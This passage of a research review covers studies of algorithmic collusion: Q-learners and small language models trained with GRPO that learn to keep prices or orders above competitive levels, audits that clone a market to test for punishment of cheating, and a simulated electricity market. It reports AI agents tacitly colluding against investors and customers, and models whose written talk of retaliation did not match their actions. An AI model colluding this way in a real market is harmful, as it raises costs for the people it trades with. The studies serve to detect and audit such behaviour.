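More noise in the market weakens the threats but strengthens the bias. Making the learners more patient raises profits in the quiet market, where the threat of later retaliation matters, but has little effect in the noisy one.

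The profit index on its own is weak evidence for either mechanism. Dou and colleagues let the traders choose among 15 order sizes, from just below the cartel's order to just above the Nash order, which in the example would be about 2.9 to 4.1. Two traders who both order 3.5 earn 17.5 each, which gives an index of 0.75, and two who pick at random from the menu average about 0.68. Noise that prevented the traders from learning anything could therefore also produce a high index. Tran and Yu provide better evidence for the bias. In their own version of the market, the bias disappeared when they also updated the value of orders the learner had not sent.

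Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because colluding requires a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say their traders lack. Dou and colleagues define collusion as requiring only that traders earn profits above the Nash level and have an opportunity to gain at the others' expense, so their definition covers both the shared mistake and the threats.

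Traders may learn to hold back even in large groups. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) simulated 100 traders who knew neither their rivals' strategies nor how many rivals they had, and prices still often ended up uncompetitive. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the profit index fell as the number of informed traders rose towards nine.

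### Who pays

In the quiet market, each informed trader earned about 54 per round, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. In the noisy market, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker broke even in both. Most of these losses would have occurred even without collusion, since the informed traders would have earned about 49 each at the Nash equilibrium.

A market maker can also gain alongside a trader. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a case where both hold the asset and value their holdings at the current price, so a higher price makes both richer on paper. The paper proves that two such learners can, without communicating, reach strategies that push the price further and further above its fundamental value.

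Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the memory or complexity of trading algorithms could backfire. It might prevent trigger strategies, but simpler learners may be more prone to abandon large orders too early.

### Cloning a market to look for punishment

Tran and Yu argue that a cartel exists only if its members enforce it. They test this by copying a running market, including every agent's history and all the random events to come. In one copy they force an agent to cheat for one round, then let both copies continue. Any difference in the rival's behaviour must come from the cheat, apart from small irregularities in how the models run.

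Tran and Yu used this audit on the Kyle market and on a game in which two firms set prices and customers gradually shift to the cheaper one. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the audit makes one of them charge 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round, it has matched the whole cut, which is a response of 1 per unit. A firm that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that firm's and the cut loses money.

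The audit also includes agents that cannot collude, such as a lone trader, and agents instructed to punish, which it should catch. Another test changes the units, for example by making all prices ten times as high. An equilibrium then looks the same relative to Nash and the cartel, but a fixed habit does not. Two Qwen3-8B traders, for example, ordered nearly the same amounts regardless of the noise, so they appeared far more competitive than Nash in a market with little noise and more restrained than a cartel in a market with a lot.

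### Punishment in pricing, none in trading

Q-learners in the pricing game punished cheating. They cut their price by 1.3 times the cheat's cut, and the cheat lost money.

In the Kyle market, Q-learners closed 86 per cent of the gap between the Nash and cartel orders, but only 46 per cent of the gap in profit. When one learner cheated, its rival did not respond, and the cheater gained 23 per cent of a round's Nash profit. Learners that maximised only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by retaliation, held back even more. The size of the orders alone would therefore have wrongly suggested a cartel.

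With little noise, the rival did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. This fits the theory of Dou and colleagues, who found that trigger strategies need many investors who ignore news. Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

Cheating is also hard to detect in this market because, with a typical value of v, the best cheat moves the total order flow by only about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. When Tran and Yu instructed language models to punish any suspiciously large total, the models so often punished rounds in which no one had cheated that they traded well above the agreed level.

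### Language models learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each session's profits with the average of similar sessions and makes the better choices more likely. They trained the model against three kinds of rival in the pricing game, then paired it with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

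| Rival in training | What the model learned | Profit of two copies (Nash = 1) | Response to a 10% cut | Result of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed markup to cost | 1.05 | 0.00 | Loses |
| One that copies the model's last price | Keep the price high | 1.50 | 0.00 | Pays |
| One that often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | 1.49 | 1.00 | Loses |

The model trained against itself learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. It still used that markup when all other prices rose tenfold, and its profit fell to about a ninth of the Nash level.

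The model trained against the copying rival and the one trained against the undercutting rival earned the same high profits, and both charged twice their cost. But the model trained against the copying rival had only learned not to cut its own price. It had never trained against a rival that cut first, so it did not respond to one. This happened in all three training runs.

The undercutting rival cheated in about half the rounds unless the model responded with a costly price war, which stopped the cheating for ten rounds. No model learned to start a price war in response. The models matched the rival's cuts instead, which did not deter it. Matching did discourage cheating between two copies of the model, but only in four of nine training runs, and narrowly in two of those. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

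Even the successful pairs deterred only large price cuts. They charged slightly more than a monopolist would, so a cut of up to 5 per cent was profitable even when the rival matched it, but a cut of 20 per cent lost money.

The price war would have been profitable, but the models tried it only 5 to 23 times per run, out of about 40,000 responses to a cheat. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, the language model learned it too, but in three of four runs it used the price war only in situations like those in training.

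These models have at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn differently. Among nine larger or untrained models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so the models' text was a poor guide to their behavior.

The audit forces only one cheat, so it can miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating. It also requires a market that researchers can copy, so it can't be run directly on a live exchange.

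### Four generators and a limited grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for punishment in a simulated power market. Four generators submit offers, and an operator buys the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line. Prices can differ between locations. Each generator sees all of these prices and its own output and profit, but not the network or how the operator sets prices. It learns how steeply its offer price should rise with output.

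The generators trained in 18 settings, with and without line limits, at three levels of demand and with three patterns of costs. Markups were modest without line limits and much higher with them, partly because of the generators' capacities. Together they can produce 157 megawatts, and demand is at most 96, so any three of them could supply everyone if power flowed freely. When a line is full, customers behind it may have to buy from a particular generator, which can then charge more without cooperating with the others.

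High prices therefore do not prove collusion here either. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three suspicious-looking settings with line limits that were stable enough to test. They asked whether rivals punish a generator that starts to maximise its immediate profit, and whether the behaviour depends on memory and patience. They also let the generators take turns choosing their best immediate response, to see whether cheating raises their profits at first but leaves them worse off later.

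| Demand | Cost differences | Rivals punish cheating | Punishment disappears without memory and patience | Cheating pays at first, then costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Low | Medium | Yes, but one of three hardly reacts | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Large | No | There was none to begin with | No |

They conclude that the two low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion, and that ordinary market power explains the high prices in the third.

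The evidence on memory and patience is weaker than it appears in the table. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected generators without memory or patience to make lower offers, but the offers did not consistently fall. They counted the test as supportive because punishment disappeared. But a generator that cannot remember a cheat cannot respond to it, so this result was almost guaranteed. Generators with memory but no patience would be a better comparison, because they could show how much of the response to cheating is just an attempt to maximise current profit.

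The training method also limits how far the results apply to competing companies. The generators act separately, but during training the critics could use information from the whole market, which rival firms would not normally share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe the results as a warning rather than as conclusive.

Even if the punishment is real, stopping it might not make electricity much cheaper in these settings. The generators without memory or patience no longer punished each other, but many of their offers stayed high, probably because the power lines were still full.
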